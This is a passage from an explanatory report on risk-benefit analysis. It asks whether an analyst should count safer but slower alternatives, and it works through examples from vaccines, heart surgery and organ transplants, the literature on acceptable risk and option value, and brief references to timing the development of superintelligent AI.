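# Should risk-benefit calculations count safer, slower routes to the same benefit?

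## What does a risk-benefit calculation compare?

Risk-benefit analysis is a family of methods for estimating the good and harm that a technology, project or policy is likely to do, and weighing one against the other. Public authorities apply it to things such as dams, food dyes and gas terminals. In *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (2005) writes that it is very likely the most used economic method for judging technological projects in the United States. A 1969 environmental law requires some form of it for federal projects that affect the environment, and almost every US regulatory agency uses it routinely.

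A risk-benefit calculation usually concludes that a project's benefits exceed its risks, or that the risk lies below some acceptable level. Supporters then cite that conclusion as a reason to go ahead, but how good a reason it is depends on what the analyst compared the project with. Many risky technologies have an alternative that would bring the same or nearly the same benefit later, with a lower risk of catastrophe. This report calls the risky option the faster route and the alternative the safer route. Leaving out the safer route can lead an analyst to approve a project they would otherwise reject.

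### A small example

Suppose a disease kills 100 people a year in a country of 10 million and will keep doing so for 20 years. A vaccine would stop the deaths at once, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the vaccine strain turns dangerous in its first weeks and kills 100,000 people.

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Vaccination prevents 2,000 deaths from the disease. The 1% chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people adds 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 expected deaths. Vaccination is therefore expected to save a net 1,000 lives.

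The vaccine is better than the baseline, in which nobody vaccinates and the disease continues for 20 years. A baseline is what the analyst assumes will happen if people do not take the option under study. The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which the option is as good in expectation as whatever the analyst compares it with. Here it is the 2,000 deaths the vaccine prevents divided by the 100,000 deaths in a catastrophe, or 2%, and the vaccine's 1% risk is below that. Suppose the health ministry has already begun a screening programme that will halve the deaths from the disease. The vaccine then prevents only 1,000 deaths, the break-even risk drops to 1%, and the same vaccine is no better than leaving things alone.

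A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a death or other loss occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. In this country, a person's hazard rate of dying from the disease is about 1 in 100,000 per year. The delay cost is the expected loss from receiving a benefit later. Delaying the vaccine by two years would lead to about 200 more deaths, the hazard rate times the population times two years.

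Most real analyses count money as well as lives and spread both over many years. Van Horn and Wilson (1976), in *The Status of Risk-Benefit Analysis*, give the most common way of adding up such streams, the net present value:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over the years from t = 0 to t = T

Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefit and the cost in year t, T is the last year the analyst considers, and r is the discount rate, which makes later effects count for less. At a rate of 5%, a benefit that arrives ten years late keeps about 61% of its value; at 1% it keeps about 91%. Van Horn and Wilson warn that the ranking of projects with very different timing can depend on the discount rate, and they advise analysts to repeat the calculation at several rates. Their warning applies to a choice between a faster and a safer route, because the benefits arrive at different times.

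The benefits and costs in a net present value formula are differences between a world with the project and a world without it, so a value above zero means the project is better than that baseline. Economists also build the baseline into their unit of measurement. As Shrader-Frechette explains, they record a person's gain or loss as a compensating variation, the sum of money that, paid or received after a change, would leave the person exactly as well off as before it. In her example, a university considers doubling its $200 parking fee to pay for a garage. One student, who has to look presentable at her job, values the change at plus $100. Another, who is living on savings, values it at minus $200. For these two alone, the total is minus $100 and the garage fails. Even if the total had been positive and the garage had passed, the calculation would not have shown whether putting gravel on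 the muddy lot would have suited both students better.

So the claim that "the benefits exceed the risks" always compares two options, even when the speaker names only one. The unnamed option is often doing nothing, and in the vaccine example, 100 people a year die if nothing is done. *Risk Within Reason*, an article on how society manages risks to life, argues that people often give too much weight to risks of commission (harm from acting) compared with risks of omission (harm from failing to act). A merit of risk-benefit arithmetic is that it counts deaths from waiting as much as deaths from an accident.

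### Starr's search for an acceptable level of risk

The modern debate began with a 1969 article in *Science* by Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. Starr tried to determine how much risk society accepts for a given benefit by using accident statistics instead of comparing named options. This approach is called revealed preferences because it infers what people want from what they have done. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote its two assumptions: that national accident records show consistent patterns of deaths from technology in public use, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to support predictions.

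Starr drew three main conclusions from the data. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. They seemed to judge other risks by comparing them with the risk of death from disease. And the risk they accepted seemed to grow with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be about eight times as risky and still be accepted.

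The geneticist Joshua Lederberg gave an early reply to Starr in a 1970 column for *The Washington Post*. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts. He treated that figure as the number of deaths society had in effect accepted in exchange for electricity, and he applied it to nuclear plants. An accident that caused ten fatal cancers among a million people would then stay within the allowance if the plant had run for two and a half years. Lederberg objected that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500. At four deaths a year, the plant would need to have run for fifteen months to offset five deaths, but for 125 years to offset 500. He also pointed out that he could pay for better wiring at home to lower his own risk of electrocution, but he would have to emigrate to escape the risk of a reactor accident, and he was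 not sure where he could go.

Otway and Cohen then tried to reproduce Starr's results from his own data. The cube rule rested partly on miners' wages, which rose with the accident rate. But a miner in a perfectly safe mine would still earn a wage. When they subtracted $2.00 an hour as pay for the basic work, the relation between risk and the remaining pay became roughly linear. The best fit was a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities in general and about 6 for involuntary ones. The involuntary fit used three data points, after they dropped a fourth to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The voluntary and involuntary curves also crossed, which made the factor of 1,000 look speculative.

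The benefit figures were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, almost a quarter of US national product per head, by estimating what the economy would lose without it. Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the output of the utility industry, though they did not claim that either figure was right. But Starr's figure compares having electricity with having none, which nobody was proposing. Under the cube rule, a tenfold difference in benefit becomes a thousandfold difference in acceptable risk, which is as large as the whole gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

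Some of Starr's approach is still useful despite these objections. Otway and Cohen credit it with studying decisions that people really made, without the artificiality of a laboratory, and they agree that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure affect which risks people will accept. They add that Starr himself hedged his numbers and that later readers treated them as something like laws. A regulator can still use accident records to see what risks people currently live with, and a new risk far outside that range deserves an explanation.

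The records don't show what choices people had. A miner who took dangerous work for slightly higher pay may have had no other offer, and a driver in 1960 could not buy a car with airbags. Reading their conduct as acceptance of the risk assumes that they turned down a safer option they could afford.

### Fischhoff's answer

A two-day meeting held for the 96th U.S. Congress (1979–1981) was about how to balance the risks of science and technology against the benefits. The organisers had planned for about 100 people, but well over 150 came on the first morning.

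In a 1980 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued that acceptable-risk problems are choices between alternatives, so no risk is acceptable in itself. Fischhoff (1994) later explained the reasoning in *Acceptable Risk* with an everyday example. People choose courses of action and accept the risks that come with them. Someone who decides to drive home accepts the danger in view of everything else about the trip. The same person might accept more danger to pass a slow car, or might reduce the danger by waiting until well after the bars have closed, if waiting is little trouble. Waiting is a safer route in the sense used here, because the driver reaches the same destination later, with fewer drunk drivers on the road. To judge whether leaving at once was worth the risk, we would need to know what the driver would have given up by waiting.

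If that is right, a single level of acceptable risk for all technologies makes little sense. Fischhoff gives the example of a rule that someone living at a plant's boundary for 70 years must face no more than a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a given emission. This rule ignores benefits, and it treats a worker who took a cheap house by the gate to avoid commuting the same as a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. The US Environmental Protection Agency had the same difficulty when a court case over vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, required it to name an acceptable risk. It surveyed the standards in use and found no fixed level that would suit every case. It listed relevant considerations, including the risks and advantages of any alternatives. Fischhoff suggested that people might do best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk".

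The search for such a level continued anyway. Kunreuther (1982), in *Risk*, describes a dispute over terminals for liquefied natural gas, where an accident is very unlikely but could be enormous. Some assessors called a site acceptable if the probability of catastrophe fell below a critical value. Others worked from the worst case and paid little attention to its likelihood. Neither approach settles whether to build a terminal at all and, if so, where best to put it, which Kunreuther identifies as the siting problem.

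In 1994, Fischhoff proposed that a technology has an acceptable level of risk if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He was objecting to the principle of potential Pareto improvement, under which a project passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they ever pay. His objection matters for any choice between speed and safety, since those who would die waiting and those who would die in an accident may be different people. But as worded, his test still has each person weigh the technology against going without it, so a technology could pass with everyone's consent even if a safer version was available. Fischhoff comes closer to demanding a better option in a footnote, where he notes that the British Health and Safety Executive preferred the word "tolerable", for risks that people accept for the time being, until a more attractive trade-off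 turns up.

### Beating the baseline and beating the best alternative

Van Horn and Wilson defined risk-benefit analysis as an evaluation of "alternative projects or policies". But they found that the alternatives listed in the environmental impact statements that US law required usually differed so little that the decision-maker had no real choice.

They also describe a shortcut for options that share a benefit: leave the benefit out and compare only how much each option costs or how many people it kills. One study of power generation did this, on the grounds that equal amounts of electricity are equally valuable. Van Horn and Wilson thought that this might hold for one extra power station but not necessarily for a large expansion. The shortcut also can't be used to decide how much to build. Comparing an option with the best alternative shows which to take, but deciding whether to take any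 requires a comparison with the baseline.

Power mowers, another of Kunreuther's cases, show how much the two comparisons can differ. Around 1980, about 75,000 people a year in the United States came into contact with moving mower blades, and nearly 10,000 of the injuries involved the amputation of fingers or toes. Compared with having no mower, the ordinary mower presumably did well, since people kept buying it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission compared it with a safer design that would add $35 to the price. On that comparison, the ordinary mower was the better choice only if the reduction in injuries was worth less than $35 per mower. The industry objected that the standard was too strict.

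On one view, an option that beats the baseline is justified because its benefits are real, people suffer while they go without them, and a critic can always imagine something better. On the other view, the option must also beat the best available alternative, because a gain over doing nothing is a poor excuse for harm that people could have avoided with little sacrifice. Shrader-Frechette applies the second view at least to methods. She argues that critics of risk-benefit analysis must do more than list its faults, because reasonable people give up a method only when they have a better one.

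Suppose that, in the vaccine example, a second vaccine would be ready in two years with an accident risk of one in 1,000. Waiting for it would lose 200 lives but avoid 900 expected deaths from an accident. The first vaccine is still expected to save 1,000 more lives than doing nothing, but 700 fewer than waiting for the second. Anyone who simply maximises expected value therefore has to side with the second view here, provided that the second vaccine is a real option. Defenders of the first view tend to dispute that condition. They can say that the safer vaccine may never arrive, or that the country may not wait for it.

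## How much does a safer route lower the risk worth taking?

In the vaccine example, the first vaccine's break-even risk is 2% compared with doing nothing, but only 0.3% compared with waiting for the second vaccine. It is lower because the second vaccine would save most of the same lives, so accepting the first vaccine's extra risk saves only the people who would die during the wait.

### Adding an alternative to the formula

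Let success be worth B and catastrophe 0. If the faster route ends in catastrophe with probability p, its expected value is (1 − p)B. The baseline is worth S, so the faster route beats it when

(1 − p)B > S, which is the same as p < 1 − S/B

The break-even risk is therefore 1 − S/B. Now add a safer route with an expected value of V. The faster route has to beat whichever of S and V is larger, so whenever V exceeds S, the break-even risk becomes

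p* = 1 − V/B

If V is smaller than S, the safer route is worse than doing nothing and the break-even risk stays at 1 − S/B. Setting the value of catastrophe at 0 suits a patient who can lose only her own remaining life. A vaccine accident also kills people who would never have caught the disease, so its value C is negative, and the break-even risk is (B − V)/(B − C).

To find V, suppose that a person faces a constant hazard rate h while she waits. Her chance of being alive after t years is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. Adding up that chance over a wait of T years gives the time she can expect to live during the wait, (1 − e^(−hT))/h. With probability e^(−hT) she reaches the end of the wait and takes the safer route, which has a residual risk q and is otherwise just as good. So

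V = (1 − e^(−hT))/h + e^(−hT)(1 − q)B

Someone with a constant hazard rate and no treatment can expect to live S = 1/h years. Substituting S for 1/h and rearranging gives V = S + e^(−hT)[(1 − q)B − S]. The safer route is worth the baseline S, plus the safer treatment's gain over S times the chance of living long enough to get it. That chance is always above zero, so a safer treatment that is better than no treatment and certain to arrive lowers the break-even risk at least a little, however slow it is.

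### One patient

A patient with heart disease might expect to live two years without surgery and 30 years after a successful operation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligent AI to this kind of surgery and notes that a patient might put off a risky operation in the hope of a safer method.

Her hazard rate is 0.5 per year, S is 2 and B is 30. If her only options are surgery now and no treatment, the break-even risk is 1 − 2/30, or 93%. Even an operation that killed nine in ten patients would raise her life expectancy from two years to three.

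Suppose a surgeon is learning a technique that cures just as well, kills 3% of patients and will be ready in six months. The patient has a 78% chance of living that long. She can expect to live 0.44 years during the wait, and the later operation adds about 0.78 × 0.97 × 30 = 22.7 years. V is then 23.1 years, and the break-even risk of surgery today falls to 23%. If surgery today has a 50% death rate, it gives her 15 expected years, which is 13 more than no treatment but eight fewer than waiting.

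| Wait for the safer operation | Chance of living that long | Value of waiting (years) | Break-even risk of operating now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 78% | 23.1 | 23% |
| 1 year | 61% | 18.4 | 39% |
| 2 years | 37% | 12.0 | 60% |
| 5 years | 8% | 4.2 | 86% |
| Never available | n/a | 2.0 | 93% |

The same equation, solved for T, gives the longest wait worth accepting:

T = (1/h) × ln{[(1 − q)B − S] / [(1 − p)B − S]}

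If surgery today would kill half of patients, she should wait up to about 18 months for the safer version. If it would kill one in ten, she should wait no more than about two months. These limits are short because her disease kills about 4% of patients like her each month they wait, so the new technique has to reduce the risk by nearly that much for each month it takes to arrive.

The formula counts 30 years from the day of the operation, however long she waits. If she would die of old age on the same date either way, the wait must be subtracted from those 30 years. The break-even risk then rises from 23% to 24% for the six-month wait and from 60% to 62% for the two-year wait.

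### Real hazard rates and real waiting lists

Medical decision analysts often treat the hazard rate, h, as constant. They estimate it from the share of patients, s, who are alive after t years, using h = −ln(s)/t, and take 1/h as the life expectancy. *Therapeutic Options in Docetaxel-Refractory Metastatic Castration-Resistant Prostate Cancer*, a cost-effectiveness study of cancer drugs, uses this method. Of people similar to the heart patient, 61% would be alive after a year, which gives h = 0.5.

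Hozo, Guyatt and Djulbegovic (2025) report in *Converting Evidence‐Based Summary of Findings Evidence Tables* that the shortcut's error in life expectancy is under a year when a disease kills more than 10% of patients a year. For a 40-year-old with a disease that kills fewer than 5% a year, the shortcut can underestimate life expectancy by up to four years. The heart patient's disease is far deadlier than that, so the shortcut should be accurate for her. But if her daily risk starts low and rises, as it does for Bostrom's patient, a short wait is less dangerous than the formula implies.

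Hozo and colleagues also show that comparing a treatment with its best alternative is ordinary practice in medicine. In their worked example, they compare taking anti-clotting drugs indefinitely with taking them for a short time, and find that a 60-year-old man can expect to live 18.8 more years on the longer course and 17.8 on the shorter one.

*Eligibility for the kidney transplant wait list* models a two-year wait for a kidney at various death rates. At 15 deaths per 100 patients per year, 26% of candidates die before they receive a kidney, and at 35 deaths per 100, half do. The formula 1 − e^(−hT) gives the same figures for these rates.

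Some transplant candidates choose directly between a faster and a safer route, because they can take an inferior organ now or wait for a better one. Husain and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes*, studied US kidney candidates and concluded that refused offers, as well as a shortage of organs, contribute to deaths on the waiting list. *All Expanded Criteria Donor Kidneys are Equal*, an analysis of UK transplant records, compares their result with British data. About 30% of the US candidates whose doctors had declined at least one kidney for them eventually died or left the list without a transplant. In the UK, 4% had done so one year after a declined offer and 12% after five years. On these figures, the same mediocre kidney could be worth taking in the US but not in the UK, although differences in follow-up and in who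 gets onto the list may explain part of the gap.

For the sickest liver patients, waiting can be more dangerous than accepting a riskier organ. *DCD liver transplant in patients with a MELD over 35* discusses livers from donors whose hearts have stopped (DCD livers), which doctors often consider riskier than livers from brain-dead donors. In a national registry, only 56.3% of very ill patients who declined a DCD liver later received one from a brain-dead donor. The others died, dropped out or left the list for other reasons. If they all died and livers from brain-dead donors carried no risk, the break-even risk of a DCD liver would be about 44%. The commentary's predicted survival with DCD livers is above 85% in carefully selected patients, so a risk of up to 15% would be well worth taking. The 44% is a rough figure because it combines deaths during the wait with other reasons for not receiving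 a liver, and the patients who declined may have differed from those who accepted.

### The shared benefit nearly cancels

Putting the formula for V into 1 − V/B shows which quantities matter most:

p* = 1 − e^(−hT)(1 − q) − (1 − e^(−hT))/(hB)

The last term is the time lived during the wait as a fraction of the benefit. As B grows, that term shrinks towards zero. What remains is the chance that a patient who waits will die, either before the safer operation or during it. When all the risks are small, this is close to q + hT, which means that the faster route is worth taking only if

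p − q < hT

The left side is the extra risk of the faster route and the right side is the chance of dying during the wait, so the size of the benefit no longer appears.

Suppose the operation gave the heart patient 300 years instead of 30. The break-even risk would rise from 93% to 99.3% against no treatment, but only from 23.0% to 24.3% against the six-month wait. At 3,000 years the two figures would be 99.9% and 24.4%, and the second could never exceed 24.5%, however large the benefit. An enormous benefit is therefore a strong reason to take the faster route when the alternative is nothing, but a very weak one when the alternative leads to the same benefit. Bostrom finds a similar limit in his AI models, where making life after a success 1,000 or 10,000 times better changes the best timing little more than a modest improvement does.

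The cancellation also means that if the people at risk from an accident are the same people who are dying while they wait, critics of the faster route can't cite the accident's severity as an extra reason to wait. A death from the accident is as bad as a death from delay. Severity does matter when an accident would also kill people who gain nothing from haste. If a failed operation also killed nine bystanders with as much to lose as the patient, the extra risk worth taking would be only about a tenth of her chance of dying during the wait. The vaccine example has this structure, which is why its break-even risk is so low even though people are dying of the disease.

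### When the safer route delivers less

Safer routes often deliver only part of the benefit. If the safer operation gives a fraction f of the 30 years, f multiplies B in the formula for V. With a six-month wait and the same 3% risk, the break-even risk is 23% if the safer operation delivers the full benefit, 38% if it delivers 80%, and 61% if it delivers half.

Even if the partial cure is available today and has no risk, V is only fB and the break-even risk is 1 − f. If a perfectly safe treatment provides 80% of the benefit, someone who simply maximises life expectancy would still accept up to a 20% risk of death to get the full benefit. The cancellation fails here because only the faster route can provide the missing fifth, which grows with B. Each percentage point of shortfall justifies about a percentage point of risk, so anyone who calls a safer route "nearly as good" should specify the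 shortfall.

A partial substitute that cures nobody can also substantially lower the risk worth taking for an immediate cure, because it can make waiting safer. Suppose a drug halves the patient's hazard rate while she waits, so that she could expect to live four years without surgery. The break-even risk of immediate surgery is 87% compared with the drug alone, not much below the 93% compared with no treatment. But the six-month wait is now much less dangerous, so the break-even risk compared with waiting drops from 23% to 13%.

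### Discounting and risk aversion

The calculations so far value every year of life equally and weight each outcome by its probability. But many people value the near future more than the distant future, or dislike gambling with their lives. The table shows the break-even risk for four attitudes, assuming the cure gives exactly 30 years. The last column adds an immediate, risk-free treatment that gives exactly 15 years.

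| Attitude | Against no treatment | Against a 6-month wait | Against a 2-year wait | Against 15 safe years now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 93% | 23% | 60% | 50% |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 90% | 23% | 60% | 39% |
| Concave utility (square root of years) | 77% | 22% | 53% | 29% |
| Risk-weighted, with squared probabilities | 82% | 24% | 60% | 29% |

Discounting makes the distant years of a long life count for less, which weakens the case for any dangerous operation. But it also makes the safer route's later benefit count for less, which makes waiting less attractive. The first effect lowers the break-even risk when the alternative is no treatment or 15 safe years, but the two effects nearly cancel out when the alternative is waiting for an equal cure.

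Under a concave utility function, each extra year adds less value than the one before. Bostrom illustrates this with a coin flip that either doubles your remaining lifespan or kills you at once, which few people would accept. Under the square-root function, 30 years are worth only about 1.4 times as much as 15, so the patient accepts a risk of at most 29% to double a guaranteed 15 years. She is also more willing to accept the two-year wait, because the years she lives while waiting come early and add a lot of value.

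The philosopher Lara Buchak locates caution somewhere else. In her theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a person may value every year equally and still give more weight to what happens if things go badly. Her risk-weighted expected utility ranks the outcomes x₁ to xₙ from worst to best and adds up the improvements between them:

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(Pᵢ)[u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summed from i = 2 to i = n

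Here u is utility, Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, and r is a risk function that runs from 0 to 1. If r(P) = P, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person has a convex r, such as r(P) = P², so a benefit with a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%. Surgery now is worth (1 − p)² × 30 years to her, which equals 15 safe years when p is 29%, the same figure the square-root function gives. She values all 30 years equally but hates the possibility of ending up with none, whereas the patient with the square-root function values the second 15 years less than the first.

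The risk-weighted figures for the two waits are almost the same as those for an ordinary maximiser, because waiting is also a gamble on the same benefit. If reaching the cure is all that matters, both the cautious and the bold should pick whichever route gives the better chance of it, since r never gives a smaller chance more weight than a larger one. Even a cautious heart patient should take surgery now if waiting for the safer route is more likely to kill her. Caution makes the most difference when the alternative is a secure but smaller benefit.

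McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) found such caution among patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery might give these patients a longer life expectancy than radiotherapy, but they could die from the operation itself. The patients were very reluctant to risk immediate death. When the researchers combined these attitudes with survival data, radiotherapy appeared to be the better choice for several of them. For stomach cancer, Doubilet and McNeil (1982) calculated that surgery raises life expectancy for average patients up to the age of 80. They concluded that it suits patients who are neutral about risk or seek it, which leaves open what more cautious patients should do.

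These attitudes are hard to measure. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) gave different groups the same choice between surgery and radiotherapy in different words. Surgery was much more attractive to people told the chance of living than to people told the chance of dying. Because rewording the question can shift a risk attitude, it is a weak basis for fixing a break-even risk to within a few points.

Buchak's theory also faces objections of principle. The encyclopedia's entry reports worries that people who follow theories of this kind may turn down free information, or make a plan and later prefer to abandon it. Either tendency would be a problem for someone waiting for a safer treatment, who needs to learn from test results and keep to her plan.

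### Can another option make an acceptable risk unacceptable?

Surgery with a 50% death rate is clearly worth having if the only alternative is no treatment. But once the patient learns that a safer operation will be available in six months, she should refuse the risky one. This may seem inconsistent, because she would have accepted it yesterday and nothing about it has changed.

Decision theorists test for this kind of inconsistency with a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the version for one person's choices, someone who picks an option from a large menu must also pick it from any smaller menu that contains it. If she always picks a single option, this means that adding an item to the menu can lead her to choose the new item but can't make her switch between the old ones.

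The patient passes the test because she ranks waiting above surgery now, and surgery now above no treatment, whether or not waiting is possible. She would fail if learning of the safer operation led her to choose no treatment. "Acceptable" here means that no better option is available, which is Fischhoff's point that no risk is acceptable in itself. The 93% and the 23% are both correct because they are answers to different questions.

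Adding an option sometimes seems to reverse a preference between two others for good reason. In a well-known example, a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. The diner takes the frog's legs as a sign of a skilled cook. The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without considering something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. One of his examples is a person who always takes the second-largest piece of cake. When an even larger piece is added, they take the piece they had previously left as the largest.

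A safer route could have either effect. The patient might infer from the hospital's work on a new technique that the present operation kills more people than her surgeon admitted, and she might then prefer no treatment to surgery now. The usual reply is that the condition applies only when a change to the menu carries no new information about the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* doubts that anyone can separate those changes from the others without relying on criteria of the same kind. The patient, though, can simply put her new estimate of p into the formula and compare again.

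Values are harder to deal with. A surgeon may feel that a patient's death during an operation is worse if a safer operation was six months away than if there was no other hope. How bad the death is then depends partly on what the alternatives were. Decision theorists can handle this by describing the two deaths as different outcomes, but if they are free to do this whenever a choice looks inconsistent, the condition no longer rules anything out. Expected life years, the measure used for the heart patient, do not reflect the difference between the two deaths.

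The comparison with the safer route justifies refusing surgery only for patients who would receive the safer operation if they lived long enough. A hospital board could break this condition by accident. Suppose it stops the present operation because a safer one is six months away, then fails to pay for the safer one. Its patients get no treatment, the option they ranked last, and each loses 13 years of life expectancy compared with having an operation with a 50% death rate.

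## What if the safer route might never arrive?

The heart patient's break-even risk of 23% is correct only if the safer operation is certain to be ready in six months. New treatments are rarely that dependable, because trials fail, money runs out, and a surgeon learning a technique may never master it. Suppose surgery today would kill 40% of patients, which gives her 0.6 × 30 = 18 expected years, and the safer operation arrives in six months with probability π. Whether she should wait depends on π and on whether she can still have today's operation if the new one never arrives.

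### The patient's fallback

If the safer operation arrives on time, waiting is worth 23.1 years, as before. If it doesn't arrive but the hospital still offers the present operation, she can expect to live 0.44 years during the wait and has a 78% chance of reaching an operation worth 18 years, which comes to 14.5 years in total. But if the present operation is no longer available after the wait, perhaps because her surgeon has retired, she gets no treatment and can expect only two years in total.

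Let V be the value of waiting if the safer operation arrives, F its value if the operation fails to arrive, and N the value of surgery now. Waiting is better when

πV + (1 − π)F > N, which is the same as π > (N − F)/(V − F)

If the present operation would still be available after waiting, F is 14.5, and the chance of the safer operation arriving must exceed about 41% for waiting to be the better choice. If waiting means losing the present operation, F is 2 and that chance must exceed about 76%.

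In both cases, a successful wait gains her 5.1 years over surgery now. The thresholds differ because an unsuccessful wait loses her 3.5 years if she can still have the present operation and 16 years if she can't. If she has an even chance of still being able to have it, the threshold is about 66%.

Keeping the present operation available can therefore matter as much as improving the odds that the safer one arrives. If those odds are 50%, waiting is worth 18.8 years when the patient can still fall back on the present operation, and 12.6 years when they can't. The patient should wait if they will have that fallback, and otherwise have surgery at once.

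### Where the idea of option value comes from

Option value is the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), for wild land that a developer wants to build on. Nobody knows how valuable the land will turn out to be in its natural state, and nobody can restore it after development. An authority that preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, when it knows more. Preservation is therefore worth more than it appears in a calculation that leaves out the chance to learn. This holds even for someone who has no dislike of risk and simply maximises expected value.

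Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), he proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions more often than they should. His example was a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests.

The heart patient could make the same mistake by planning with an average death rate. Suppose the new operation will be ready in six months and is equally likely to kill 3% or 97% of patients, and test results will show which rate is correct before she has to choose. She can then take the new operation if it kills 3% and the present one if it kills 97%, so waiting gives her an expected 18.8 years, compared with 18 for surgery now. If she used only the new operation's average death rate of 50%, she would see no reason to wait, because that is worse than today's 40%.

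Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to companies. A firm that builds a factory usually can't recover the money if demand collapses. As Pindyck explains, a firm that invests gives up the option of waiting for new information, and the value of that option is part of the cost of investing. The usual rule, to invest if the net present value is above zero, leaves this cost out. In their book on investment under uncertainty, Dixit and Pindyck stress that the information a firm waits for will be better but never complete.

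Surgery now passes the usual rule, but having it means the patient can no longer wait for the safer operation. Waiting is worth 18.8 years if the safer operation has a 50% chance of arriving and she can still have the present one if it doesn't. When she subtracts those years from the value of surgery now, the result is a loss of 0.8 years.

Option value strengthens the case for waiting but doesn't always settle it. If the safer operation has only a 30% chance of becoming available, waiting is worth 17.1 years even with the current operation as a fallback, so she should have the current operation today.

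### Deaths during the wait are irreversible too

Arrow and Fisher's land is a favourable case for delay because preserving it for a year destroys nothing. But the heart patient has a 22% chance of dying within six months, and if she does, she loses the chance to have either operation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that the word "irreversible" is less informative than it sounds, because time runs in one direction and any loss is in a sense irreversible. Someone who opposes the faster route because a catastrophe would be permanent also has to count the deaths of people who were waiting as permanent.

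How much these deaths matter depends on the hazard rate. If the patient's disease were half as deadly, the safer operation would need more than a 17% chance of arriving to be worth waiting for, instead of 41%. If the disease were twice as deadly, the chance would have to exceed 99%, even if she could still fall back on the present operation.

### Waiting may teach nothing

The value of waiting also depends on what happens in the meantime. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis adds the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues more broadly that delay can be better than acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the action itself will improve. It also warns that delay often shrinks the benefit and sometimes means missing the chance to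 act.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. The assumption is reasonable if researchers elsewhere are testing the new operation, but wrong if surgeons can learn to make the operation safer only by performing it. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Christophe Charlier studies the extreme case, in which a decision-maker gets new information only by making an irreversible commitment. He shows that the argument for waiting can then disappear, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

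Many technologies fall between these two cases. A small trial gives some information and exposes few people, but it may not reveal a harm that appears only after wide use. An argument for waiting is therefore incomplete without an account of who will learn what during the delay, and how.

The longer the safer operation takes to arrive, the more reason the patient has to doubt that it ever will. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the technique can be made to work and that, if it can, it has a 75% chance of being ready within any six-month period. The chance that it arrives in the first six months is 45%, just enough to justify waiting. If it hasn't arrived by then, she should lower her estimate that it can work at all from 60% to 27%. The chance that it arrives in the next six months is then only 20%, so she should have the present operation rather than wait again.

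### Demsetz's nirvana objection

People who compare a good option with an imaginary perfect one may end up with neither. The economist Harold Demsetz raised this objection in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), five years before Arrow and Fisher's article. He criticized what he called the nirvana approach, in which economists compare an existing, imperfect institution with an ideal and treat any difference as a reason for reform. He wanted them to compare it with other institutions that could really exist. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, Arrow was the economist he accused of taking the nirvana approach. In the passage that opens Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), Demsetz warns of three fallacies: that the grass is always greener elsewhere, that there is such a thing as a free lunch, and that people could be different.

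If the safer operation the heart patient can realistically hope for has a 3% death rate and only a 20% chance of arriving, waiting for it is worth 16.2 years, nearly two fewer than surgery now. She commits the first fallacy if she instead compares surgery now with a perfectly safe operation that is certain to be ready in six months. Waiting for that operation would be worth 23.8 years, so surgery now would wrongly look like a poor choice.

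Waiting indefinitely would be worse. Suppose the safer operation has a 20% chance of arriving in each six-month period, and she refuses the present operation each time the safer one hasn't arrived. She can then expect to live about 13 years, five fewer than if she had surgery at once. Each refusal may seem reasonable because the safer operation could be only months away. She can avoid waiting indefinitely by deciding beforehand when she will stop.

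Demsetz's objection still lets us count some alternatives that have yet to arrive. An operation with a known death rate and a 50% chance of being ready in six months is a real prospect, and the formula gives it a value. If only finished products counted, nobody could justify waiting for a replacement, however close it was. The objection also applies to the faster route. Its supporters sometimes assume it will work exactly as promised, then compare it with the present and all its faults.

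### When the whole society is at risk while it waits

Besides deaths from disease, a society that delays a technology may face catastrophes from the technologies it already has, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If further progress would remove those dangers, slowing down prolongs them.

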